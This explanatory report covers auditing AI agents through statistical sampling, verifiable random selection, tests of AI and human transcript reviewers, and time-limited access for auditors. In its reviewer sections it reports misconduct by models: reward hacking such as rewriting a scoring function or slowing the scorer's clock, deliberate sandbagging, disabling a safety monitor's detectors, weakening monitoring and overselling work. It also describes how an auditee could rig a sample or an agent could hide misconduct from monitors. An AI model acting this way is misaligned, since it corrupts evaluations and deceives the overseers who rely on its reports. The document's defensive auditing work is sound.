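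To estimate how much money an agent paid out wrongly, an auditor can treat each dollar as a sampling unit. A $200 refund is then four times as likely to be sampled as a $50 one. Financial auditors call this monetary unit sampling and use it to focus on large items.

Whatever the unit, a sample can only contain items on the list it is drawn from. The PCAOB says auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and tells them to start from a source that includes the omissions. To look for sales missing from a company's books, for example, they sample shipping documents and check whether each shipment was recorded as a sale. At the shop, no sample from the agent's log will include a payment that appears only in the payment service's ledger, so the auditor has to reconcile the log with the ledger first or sample from the ledger.

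The population also depends on the period sampled, so a sample from the first week of March doesn't establish how the agent handles the rush of returns after Christmas. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a procedure for auditing generative AI systems with constructed test conversations, makes the same point about its own rates. Drawing more transcripts reduces the uncertainty about the population they came from, but applying the result to another population, such as real customer traffic, requires a separate argument.

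If the shop can't produce the transcript of a run the auditor selected, Zhao and colleagues would classify the run as undecidable, which could reward a shop for losing records. Financial auditing is stricter. IAASA requires auditors to count a selected item as a deviation if they can't check it and no other evidence is adequate. They may substitute another item only where the check doesn't apply, such as when a cheque was properly cancelled. Under the same rules, the shop's auditor could replace a run in which the customer left before asking for anything, but would count a lost transcript as a violation.

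### What a clean sample supports

Let p be the share of runs that break the policy, and let n be the number of runs that the auditor draws at random. A single run complies with probability 1 − p. All n comply with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the sample contains at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.5% of runs are faulty, a random sample of 300 runs has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.995^300) of including at least one faulty run. An auditor would therefore miss the fault about one time in five, even if it affected 50 customers a week.

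The formula treats each draw as independent of the others, which is nearly true when the sample is a small part of a large population. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for checking a company that trains models on a client's behalf, contains the exact version for a sample that never includes the same item twice. If k of N items are bad and the auditor draws s of them, the chance of including at least one bad item is

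1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × …

with s fractions in the product. The table applies this to the refund agent.

| Bad runs among 10,000 | Chance with 60 runs read | With 300 runs read | With 3,000 runs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 6% | 26% | 97% |
| 50 | 26% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A random sample is likely to find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If the agent sends one refund to a fraudster among 10,000 runs, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time. The table assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the transcripts. Reviewers miss some, so the real chances of detection are lower.

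Now suppose that the auditor reads 300 runs and finds nothing wrong. The rate could still be above zero, so the auditor asks how high it could be before a clean sample would become surprising. The convention is to call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor samples 300 runs at random and finds no bad ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of bad runs is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of runs sampled, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A rate of about 1% would still mean about 100 bad runs a week if the agent does 10,000 runs a week.

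The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many audits. If the true rate were 1% or more, fewer than one sample in twenty would come up clean. It isn't the probability that this shop's rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the auditor knew about the shop beforehand.

The same calculation explains an example in the PCAOB's standard. An auditor with a tolerable deviation rate of 5% who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. The upper bound in that case is 4.9%. With two deviations, the observed rate would be only 3.3%, but the upper bound would rise to about 10%, and under the standard the auditor may then conclude that the risk is unacceptably high.

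A shop can use the auditors' method, but it shouldn't use their 5% rate. Financial auditors apply that kind of rate to controls, such as a required signature on a payment, and a payment without the signature may still be correct. But a breach of refund rule 3 means the money has gone to the wrong account, and at 5% the shop would accept 500 bad runs a week.

Stricter limits on the error rate require much larger samples. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns software that flags AI-written text, calculates that an audit needs 2,995 clean items to support an error rate below 0.1%. If the population is only 10,000 runs, the exact formula reduces this to about 2,600, but reading that many would still take more than 430 hours. For most samples, the size of the population hardly matters, as both auditing standards note. A clean sample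 of 300 from a million runs also supports a rate below about 1%, but that still allows for up to about 10,000 bad runs.

Auditors can build up evidence over time instead. If they read 300 runs in each of four weeks and find nothing, the 1,200 clean runs suggest that the average rate for the month was below 0.25%. The rate could still have been higher in one of those weeks if the shop switched to a new model halfway through. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) reports audits of AI research agents, and each audit consists of 96 repeated episodes. (With 96 episodes, the chance of seeing an event that happens 1% of the time is about 62%.) The paper treats the episodes as independent only for one fixed configuration. The shop's auditor should likewise report separately on the runs before and after a change of model.

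Drawing a conclusion from each of several clean samples also raises the chance that at least one conclusion is wrong. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the conclusions. An auditor needs 299 clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that one agent's rate is below 1%. To have 95% confidence that the rates of ten agents are all below 1%, the auditor needs 528 clean runs from each. The three refund rules don't require this adjustment if the 300 runs broke none of them, because the bound already covers runs that break any rule.

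### When the sample contains a violation

If one of the 300 runs is bad, the best estimate is 0.33%, or about 33 bad runs in the week, and the upper bound rises from 0.99% to about 1.6%. The shop will probably call the case a fluke. IAASA lets an auditor treat a deviation as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has established with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't affect the rest of the population.

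The auditor also has to investigate the cause of the error. Suppose the refund went to an old card because the customer had two cards on file. The auditor can have the shop pull every run from that week in which a customer had two cards, and check them all. The standard suggests extending the check in this way when errors share a feature, and adds that such errors may be intentional.

The auditor can't keep reading until the result looks better, because the bounds hold only for a sample size chosen in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that an audit whose stopping point depends on its results needs a different calculation. If a shop could ask for another 100 runs after every bad result, and stop as soon as the average fell below 1%, it would pass too often.

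### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a plain random sample, most of the runs the auditor examines will be ordinary. If the shop worries most about large refunds, the auditor can divide the population into groups, called strata, and treat them differently. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any items for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, and to sample from the rest.

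At the shop, the auditor might read all 500 runs with the largest refunds and a random 300 of the other 9,500. Suppose 10 of the 500 are bad, and 3 of the 300. The 10 are a full count, but each run in the sample stands for 9,500/300, or about 32 runs. The estimate for the week is

10 + 3 × 9,500/300 = 10 + 95 = 105 bad runs

or 1.05% of 10,000. Simply adding the findings together would give 13 out of 800, or 1.6%, which is too high because the auditor deliberately read more of the runs that were likelier to be bad. The same weights work for money. If the three refunds in the sample overpaid customers by $150 in total, the estimate for the 9,500 runs is $4,750.

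Almost all of the estimate comes from three transcripts, so it is very imprecise. With three bad runs in 300, the 95% upper bound for the smaller refunds is about 2.6%, so the week's total could be as high as about 250. Reading the 500 largest refunds removed the sampling risk for those refunds but did not reduce it for the rest.

An auditor can also sample at different rates according to risk, as long as every run has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose a tool returned an error in 400 of 10,000 runs, and the auditor reads 100 of those and 200 of the other 9,600. Each run read in the first group represents 4 runs, and each in the second represents 48. If the auditor finds five bad runs among those with errors and one among the rest, the estimate is 5 × 4 + 1 × 48 = 68 bad runs. The drawback of sampling the low-risk group so thinly is that the one bad run found there adds more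 than twice as much to the estimate as the other five combined.

Researchers who study agents sometimes balance their samples for variety. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses 100 sessions from a pool of 716 in which people worked with a programming agent. A random 100 would have included about 30 from one codebase, so the researchers drew from each codebase in turn to get a wider range of situations. But a plain average over such a sample doesn't estimate the rate for the pool, because sessions from small codebases count for more than their share. An auditor who balances a sample has to reweight the results to match the pool before quoting a rate.

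### Searching for warning signs

Auditors can also search directly for runs that look suspicious. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends looking at transcripts with tool errors, runs that nearly reached their length limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. At the shop, an auditor might look for refunds paid after the agent first refused, or for several customers' refunds sent to the same card.

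A targeted search can find rare violations much more reliably than a random sample. If ten refunds went to one fraudster's card, a search for repeated cards finds all ten, while a random sample of 300 runs has only a 26% chance of including at least one.

But the search doesn't produce a violation rate. Suppose the auditor pulls 40 suspicious runs and finds that 12 broke the policy. The 12 out of 40 measures how well the warning sign predicts violations, not how often the agent breaks the policy. The auditor knows that at least 12 of the week's 10,000 runs, or 0.12%, broke the policy, but has learned nothing about violations that leave no such sign. If all 40 are fine, the auditor still can't put any upper limit on the rate among the other 9,960.

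An audit can include both a random sample and a targeted search if the report keeps their results apart. The auditor can use the search findings to contradict a claim about "every refund" and to direct repairs, and estimate the rate from the random sample alone. Mixing the results could make the shop look worse than it is because the auditor searched well, or better than it is because the search used the wrong signs.

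### Runs that share a cause

Agents repeat the same behavior more than people do. If an instruction is ambiguous, the same model may misread it in the same way in every run that uses it. Ten runs that share such a cause give the auditor less information than ten unrelated ones, because after the first few the auditor can guess how the others will turn out.

This matters when an auditor selects runs in groups. It may be easier to pick 30 products at random and read ten refunds for each, since the auditor then has to learn each product's terms only once. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

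1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation within groups. It is 0 if runs in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a group's runs always comply or fail together. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 300 runs provide about as much information as 300/2.8, or 107, independent runs. If all of them are clean, the upper bound is about 2.8% instead of 1%, or about 280 bad runs a week.

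This is an approximation because the formula assumes groups of equal size with the same correlation in each. The formula also describes the uncertainty of an average, so using it in the bound for a sample with no violations is a further approximation. The auditor has to take the correlation from earlier audits or guess it, because such a sample can't show whether violations cluster.

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs in which an agent helped simulated customers of a phone company. The agent had attempted each of 114 tasks four times. It never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message. If the 456 runs were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66%. Huang called that figure optimistic and counted the 114 tasks as the independent units, which raises the bound to 2.6%.

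An auditor can avoid this problem for the week in question by drawing each of the 300 runs separately and at random from the complete list. The 1% bound then holds for that week's 10,000 runs, whatever they have in common. The problem returns if the shop uses the result to predict later weeks. All 10,000 runs may have used the same model and instructions, and next month's customers may ask for something that this model consistently gets wrong.

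### A sample that the auditee cannot foresee

These calculations assume that nobody influenced the selection. If the shop draws the sample itself, it can draw several times and hand over the one with the fewest problems. If it learns the selection before the records are final, it can edit the 300 transcripts the auditor will read and leave the other 9,700 unchanged. The auditor should therefore draw the sample, and only after the records can no longer be changed.

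Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a procedure that outsiders can check as well. At the shop, a simplified version would have four steps:

1. On Sunday night, the shop deposits the number of runs and a fingerprint of the full list with an outside witness.
2. A public randomness beacon, which is a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule, releases its next value. Neither the shop nor the auditor could have known it on Sunday night.
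3. A program that both sides agreed on beforehand combines this value with the fingerprint to get a seed, the number from which it computes the selection. The same seed always selects the same 300 runs, so anyone can repeat the draw.
4. The shop hands over those 300 transcripts, and the auditor checks each one against the fingerprint. A missing transcript counts as a failure.

A network of organisations runs the beacon in their design and jointly produces a value every three seconds, so no single organisation controls it. An auditor could also roll dice, as some election auditors do, but then people who weren't in the room have to trust that the auditor didn't arrange the result with the shop. Some proposals for auditing how companies train models also have the company fix its records first. In *OVIG* (2026), the seed depends partly on public randomness that appears only after the company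 has committed to its evidence.

A shop could still try to cheat in step 1 by depositing several versions of the list, since swapping two runs changes the fingerprint and therefore the sample. It could then wait for the beacon and present only the version that gives the most favourable sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for an auditor who checks 100 of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. A single draw misses all ten bad items 35% of the time, but this rises to 88% if the shop can secretly choose among five draws.

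To prevent this, the two sides name the audit in advance, and the witness accepts only one list under that name. The auditor has to ask the witness directly which list it holds, because the shop might otherwise abandon an unlucky draw, blame a technical fault and start again under another name. Karamuk and colleagues have tested their software on local servers but not yet in a real audit. They say the procedure can't establish that the list was complete. If the shop left 400 crashed runs off the list on Sunday night, a random draw can't select any of them.

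### Whether software makes sampling obsolete

Auditors sample because people read slowly, but software can read much faster. Trullion, which sells audit software, argues in a guide to sampling that assumptions about how much a team can test are starting to change. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists existing tools that search agent transcripts for problems, including Docent and Inspect Scout. If a program can read all 10,000 runs, it isn't clear why auditors should sample only 300.

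For the refund rules, the objection is largely right. A program can check every refund at almost no cost, and it would find the single misdirected payment that a sample of 300 misses 97% of the time. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm of a wrong conclusion, and that justification no longer applies when examining everything is cheap.

Sampling is still useful for questions that require judgement, such as whether the agent understood what the customer wanted. A language model can read the transcripts, but people have to follow up on what it flags. Suppose it checks each run against 20 criteria, with a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a breach of each. According to a formula in *ASSERT*, which assumes that the errors are independent, it would flag about 18% of compliant runs (1 − 0.99^20). For 10,000 compliant runs, that means about 1,800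 false alarms and 300 hours of reading. The shop would also have to let the software process every customer's conversation, whereas a sample exposes only a few hundred.

A program can also read every record and still miss violations. The PCAOB warns that auditors may apply a procedure to all transactions and still miss an error, because the procedure was wrong for the purpose or because they didn't recognise the error when they saw it.

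In Huang's example, all 456 phone-company runs went through several automated checks. The benchmark's own check, which looks only at the outcome, failed 231 runs. A program that tested 19 of the company's rules brought the number of flagged runs to 391. A check on whether the recorded facts supported the agent's actions raised it to 401, and a monitor trained to predict failures raised it to 407. In 30 runs, the agent broke the rules by restoring a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended. The outcome check had passed 22 of these runs. In another run, which broke none of the 19 rules, the agent read twice that a customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then sold them a $2 top-up.

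Huang used simple stand-ins for published checking methods, so a single check might have found more with better software. He doesn't treat the 49 runs that no check flagged as evidence of compliance, because each check tested for only one kind of failure.

An auditor can learn what software missed by sampling the runs it did not flag. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* shows that this takes less reading than sampling the whole population, because missed cases can only be among the items left out. Suppose the shop's software flags 200 runs, and staff read all of them. The auditor then draws a random 300 from the 9,800 runs it did not flag. If the auditor finds no problems in those 300, the software missed fewer than about 97 of the 9,800 runs, or about 1%.

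That is almost the same limit as the 300 clean runs gave without any software. The software finds violations that a sample would miss, and the shop can correct them, but the auditor's assurance about the remaining runs still depends on how many of them someone has read. If the auditor finds a violation that the software missed and the shop adjusts the software to catch it, the auditor needs a fresh sample to test the new version, because the shop has fitted that version to the old sample.

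## Tests of human and AI reviewers who read agent records

The bounds from a clean sample hold only if the reviewer recognises every violation in the transcripts. Human and AI reviewers both miss some violations and flag some compliant runs, so an auditor has to measure these errors before relying on a reviewer.

### Why auditors turn to AI reviewers

Reviewing a refund conversation might take about ten minutes, but many agents leave far longer records. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the evidence from the July attack on Hugging Face as about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of this evidence and warned that their AI analysts were often unreliable. OpenAI is now searching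 its logs for other breaches, reportedly spending more than $500,000 a day (The Indian Express, *When AI agents slip the leash*).

Judging a transcript also takes longer than reading it. In *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates deceptive behaviour over long tasks, a human expert needed three hours to check 16 rounds of one interaction.

AI companies therefore usually have AI monitors read the transcripts of agents working inside the company, and people look at what the monitors flag, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. AI reads far more of the records than people do. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims AI reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, while people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week.

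### How researchers test a reviewer

To test a reviewer, researchers need agent runs whose correct verdicts they already know. They can plant violations, by telling an agent to misbehave or by altering a transcript, or have people label misbehaviour that arose by itself. They then mix these runs with compliant ones, hide the labels from the reviewer and compare the reviewer's verdicts with the correct ones.

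Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of compliant runs that the reviewer passes. A test has to measure both, because a reviewer that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,010 samples that pair misbehaviour with harmless counterparts, which makes it harder for a reviewer to do well by reacting to the topic alone. It reports the miss rate (100% minus sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity).

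Many AI reviewers give each run a suspicion score, and the auditor sets the threshold for flagging a run. A lower threshold catches more violations but produces more false alarms, so two reviewers can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate or across all thresholds. To compare them across all thresholds, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant run. AUROC is 0.5 for a reviewer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

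### Hall and Thompson's experiment

Andy Hall and Dan Thompson built their study on MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts that METR (2025) published alongside the results of its own tests. The transcripts come from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, judged 1,014 benign and found behaviour that could distort an evaluation in the other 1,676.

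The tests concern two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. An agent reward hacks when it gets a good result by exploiting the scoring or ignoring the task's restrictions, and it sandbags when it deliberately does worse than it could. MALT has 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. METR found no severe sandbagging in its existing runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or quietly refuse tasks. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, and METR had another model edit the mentions out.

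Each AI reviewer read a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR set the threshold so that reviewers would flag 5% of benign runs, about as many as its staff could recheck during an evaluation. At that threshold, its best reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson repeated the tests a year later with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset of risky things that agents had done for real users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have changed this, but kept close to METR's wording so that the results stayed comparable. Auditors should check beforehand whether the model they plan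 to use refuses the task.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives GPT-5's rate for reward hacking as 98% and the range for sandbagging as 71–81%. Every reviewer recognised one case in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem. It found that its code shared a software library with the grader, and rewrote the scoring function so that every answer passed. The reviewers missed some subtler cases.

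False alarms increased as the researchers tried to catch every violation. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, so three in five flags would be wrong, though the ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not feasible where an auditor must catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

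Their result for reward hacking is well above METR's 87%, although both teams used GPT-5 and nearly the same prompt. METR used about a hundred examples, so chance alone could move its figure by about seven points either way, which is not quite enough to explain the difference. The teams may have scored different selections of transcripts. METR thought its reviewers could improve because they had missed a few obvious cases. In one, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead slowed the scorer's clock a thousandfold. The reviewer, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

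METR also hid the agents' written reasoning from the reviewers. This had little effect on detecting reward hacking, which shows up in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent meant to fail should therefore ask whether the auditee keeps the agent's written reasoning.

### Comparisons with human reviewers

Other experiments compare AI reviewers directly with people. *CI-Work* (2026) tests whether office agents include sensitive information in messages when they should leave it out. Three people judged each agent's final action, and any two of them agreed 84–86% of the time. An AI judge agreed with each person 83–91% of the time, so it seemed about as good as another person. It matched the majority verdict in 88% of cases, but in 38 of the 43 mismatches the people saw a leak and the judge didn't. The 88% figure alone would not show an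 auditor that nearly all of the judge's errors favoured the agent.

Reviewers' errors also vary with the question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the majority labels of three human annotators on 200 runs by programming agents. The models agreed strongly with the annotators about file reading, the integrity of the working environment and resource exhaustion. They did worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action through a long log and work out the combined effect. At the shop, a reviewer can see a refund to the wrong card from two fields, but has to follow the whole conversation to see that the agent refunded the wrong item.

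*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* found that its AI reviewers broadly agreed with human graders, except that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could barely distinguish runs with tool failures from runs without them, though it did better on the other criteria. A reviewer that does well on one kind of violation may therefore be useless for another, so an auditor has to test a reviewer on each rule separately.

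The AI auditor in *LH-Deception* disagreed with the human expert on one of 16 judgements, a false alarm in which it called a newly proposed threshold a falsification because the cited source didn't contain it. It treated a simple arithmetic slip as innocent and a tenfold inflation of an important number as falsification. One expert and one interaction are too few to estimate an error rate.

None of these comparisons measures how many violations people miss, because people's labels are treated as the correct answers. A violation that both the annotators and the AI overlook counts as a correct verdict. In *Hearsay*, the researchers knew the truth because they had altered the records themselves, and even the best readers noticed only half of the alterations. *SHADE-Arena*, a set of simulated tasks with hidden sabotage, reports that leading models detect subtle attacks that people might miss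 in a long transcript, but sometimes accept a plainly false justification for the attack. The best model had an AUROC of 0.87.

### What reviewer errors do to the refund audit

Suppose that 50 of the refund agent's 10,000 runs in a week break the policy, and that an AI reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% reads all 10,000.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
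| Compliant runs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 239 flags, or 17%, are correct. The reviewer wrongly flags just 2% of compliant runs, but there are 199 times as many compliant runs as violations. With the 5% false-alarm rate from the MALT tests and a sensitivity of 98%, the reviewer would find 49 of the violations and raise about 500 false alarms.

The reviewer flags 2.39% of all runs, almost five times the true violation rate of 0.5%. An auditor who knows the reviewer's error rates can correct for this. If p is the true rate, the flagged rate is

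flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.0239 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The correction recovers the right answer here because the example supplies the exact error rates. When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity has a large effect on the estimate. If the auditor believed the specificity was 98.2%, the formula would give a violation rate of 0.75%, or 75 violations instead of 50. At 97.8% it would give about 24, and at 97.5% the estimate would be negative. A test on 1,000 compliant runs can measure a specificity of 98% only to within about one percentage point, so the true violation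 rate could be anywhere between zero and about 1.8%. Hall and Thompson's favourable verdict on estimating how common misbehaviour is therefore holds only when violations are fairly common or when people check the flags.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to look for severe misconduct in 8,600 real programming sessions. In a public dataset, the judge flagged agents for weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and for seriously overselling their work in 1.8%. A judge with 98% specificity could produce such figures from sessions with no misconduct. But the same judge flagged only 0.0% and 0.1% of the sessions from Transluce's own programming work, so its false-alarm rate there must have been very low. The researchers also designed the rubric to avoid false positives in severe cases. The comparison makes it likely that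 most of the 1.9% are real cases, unless the public sessions differ in some way that confuses the judge.

Missed violations also weaken the conclusion from a clean sample. The upper bound of about 1% from 300 clean runs assumes a perfect reviewer. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity recognises only 0.8 × p of the runs as violations, so the 1% limits that product and not p itself:

p ≤ 1% / 0.80 = 1.25%

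The week could then contain 125 violations instead of 100. To get back to 1%, the auditor would need about 375 clean runs. At 98% specificity, the sample of 300 would also produce about six false alarms, which somebody would have to examine before calling the sample clean.

### Errors that the reviewer shares with the agent

These calculations assume that the reviewer misses violations at random, but a reviewer that uses the same model as the refund agent may share its mistakes. For example, if the agent misreads "30 days from delivery" as 30 days from dispatch, a reviewer that misreads the rule the same way will pass every run in which the difference matters. Its sensitivity for that fault is then zero, even if its average sensitivity is high.

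A reviewer can also take the agent's side without sharing its model. METR noticed its AI analysts uncritically adopting the perspective of the agent in the transcript, but nobody compared them with analysts from another company. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models favour others from the same company but have not yet reported a result. The case for choosing a reviewer from a different model family therefore rests mostly on reasoning so far. Different companies also train on much of the same text, so using another company's model doesn't guarantee different errors.

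An auditor can measure how much a second reviewer adds. Suppose the second reviewer also has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the auditor investigates any run that either reviewer flags. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 4% of violations (0.2 × 0.2), so together they find 48 of the 50, but false alarms rise from 199 to about 394. If they miss exactly the same violations, they still find only 40. To estimate how much their misses overlap, the auditor gives both reviewers the same 100 planted violations and counts the ones that neither flags. About four would suggest unrelated errors. Fifteen would put the pair's sensitivity at only 85%, and the auditor might do better to spend the money on human reading.

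*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reports results for this "either" rule and for another that gives more weight to agreement between reviewers. If the reviewers' errors were unrelated and the shop's auditor investigated only the runs that both flagged, about four false alarms would remain, but the auditor would find only 32 of the 50 violations.

People also have to check the flags. Reading all 239 flagged runs would take about 40 hours and remove the false alarms. The auditor could then divide the 40 confirmed violations by the sensitivity of 80% to estimate 50 violations in total, without knowing the specificity. But if people read only flagged runs, as in the arrangement GovAI describes, they never learn which violations the reviewer missed.

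Even if a random sample of 300 unflagged runs contains no violations, the reviewer could still have missed up to about 97 among all the unflagged runs. If it missed 97, it found only 40 of 137 violations, a sensitivity of 29%. Such a sample can reveal a serious failure by the reviewer, such as missing a fault that affects hundreds of runs, but it can't confirm a sensitivity of 80%.

Human reviewers are not fully independent of the AI either. Reviewers who receive an agent's own account of its work tend to accept its stated intent, according to an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI that Help Net Security describes. An auditor can reduce this influence by mixing flagged and unflagged runs, and by withholding the agent's summary and the AI reviewer's verdict until the human reviewer has recorded a judgement.

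To measure a reviewer's sensitivity with any precision, the auditor needs test cases with known violations. At the shop, they could make these by copying real transcripts and changing the receiving card or the delivery date. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100 such violations, its true sensitivity to them is probably between about 71% and 87%. At 71%, the upper bound on the violation rate from 300 clean runs rises to about 1.4%.

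The test cases have to be new because a model may have been trained on published ones. METR kept about a third of MALT private for this reason. The public part had been online for months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so Astra could have been trained on some of the transcripts it reviewed, while GPT-5 came out before MALT did. New cases are also needed when the agent changes. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers note that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while its monitor still applies rules written for the old one.

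### From planted violations to real ones

How well a test result applies to real violations depends on the type of violation. A planted refund to the wrong card looks the same in the records as a real one, so a reviewer that catches the first should catch the second. Test cases resemble real ones much less when an agent tries to hide its misconduct. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, that real sandbagging could look like the work of a weaker model, and that a single transcript may not reveal it at all. It considers strong results on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. Anthropic names the same limitation for one of its own auditing experiments, which covered only overt sabotage. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to fix a crashing safety monitor instead made all the monitor's detection functions return empty results.

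Unprompted examples are more realistic, but researchers have to find them first. METR found its examples of reward hacking through unusual scores, keyword searches and some AI classification, and then had people confirm each case. The test omits cases these methods missed, which are probably also the hardest for an AI reviewer to find. The 87% and 98% are therefore more likely to be too high than too low as estimates for real reward hacking.

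Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, has raised similar doubts about tests of whole models. It criticised a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview for relying on exercises in which auditors look for a deliberately planted fault. It argued that the exercises did not clearly represent the actual assessment, and noted that auditors had failed to catch a planted fault in a model of Mythos's level.

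Tests that present one run at a time also leave out violations spread over several runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read traces one at a time miss failures visible only across traces. A reviewer who catches every violation contained in a single run would still pass both halves of a $300 refund that the agent split across two runs. The auditor has to plant violations of this kind too, and give the reviewer all the runs that concern an order.

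Sensitivity may also fall once agents expect a reviewer. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents an economic model in which stronger auditing deters some misconduct but leaves the remaining violations better hidden. If the model is right, an auditor who divides this year's confirmed violations by last year's sensitivity will underestimate this year's total.

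## How outside auditors are given access limited by time and purpose

A reviewer, human or AI, can judge only the transcripts that the audited company provides. Companies usually give an employee a login that lasts as long as the job and gives access to most of the team's work. An outside auditor with such a login could keep reading customers' conversations long after the audit, and so could anyone who stole it. To avoid this, the company and the auditor can agree on a grant, which gives one person access to particular records for a limited time and a specific purpose.

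### From the question to the deletion

A complete grant takes nine steps:

1. The auditor writes down the question, precisely enough that both sides would recognise an answer.
2. The auditor lists the records and fields that the question requires, and the period they come from.
3. Someone responsible for the data approves the list, or gives a written reason for each refusal.
4. The auditee's login system issues a credential to one named person. The credential is read-only, so its holder can't change or delete anything.
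5. The auditor works in a controlled workspace, a computer environment in which people can search and calculate but can't copy records out.
6. The workspace logs every query the auditor makes.
7. The credential stops working at the set time without anyone having to cancel it.
8. An auditor who needs longer explains why, and the approver decides again.
9. The auditor returns or deletes the records and keeps only the working papers behind the opinion.

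The manager of the agent under review shouldn't be the approver in step 3, because the manager has a reason to refuse. In step 9, the auditor can keep the fingerprints of the deleted records in case of a later dispute.

The query log in step 6 protects the auditee from snooping and the auditor from false accusations of it, but it also shows what the auditor suspects. If managers at the shop can watch the queries live, they may see that the auditor has started looking at gift cards and prepare for the question. To prevent this, a third party could hold the log until the reading is over. AI testing has a similar problem, since a company that sees the test questions can train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

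### Just-in-time access

Security engineers call steps 4 to 8 just-in-time access. In an older system, an administrator adds a person to a group, and the person keeps the group's permissions until somebody remembers to remove them. With just-in-time access, nobody holds the permission by default. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, for example, separates people who are eligible for a role from people who have activated it. An eligible person gives a reason, an approver agrees, and the system issues a credential that contains an expiry time. Every service that receives the credential checks whether it has expired.

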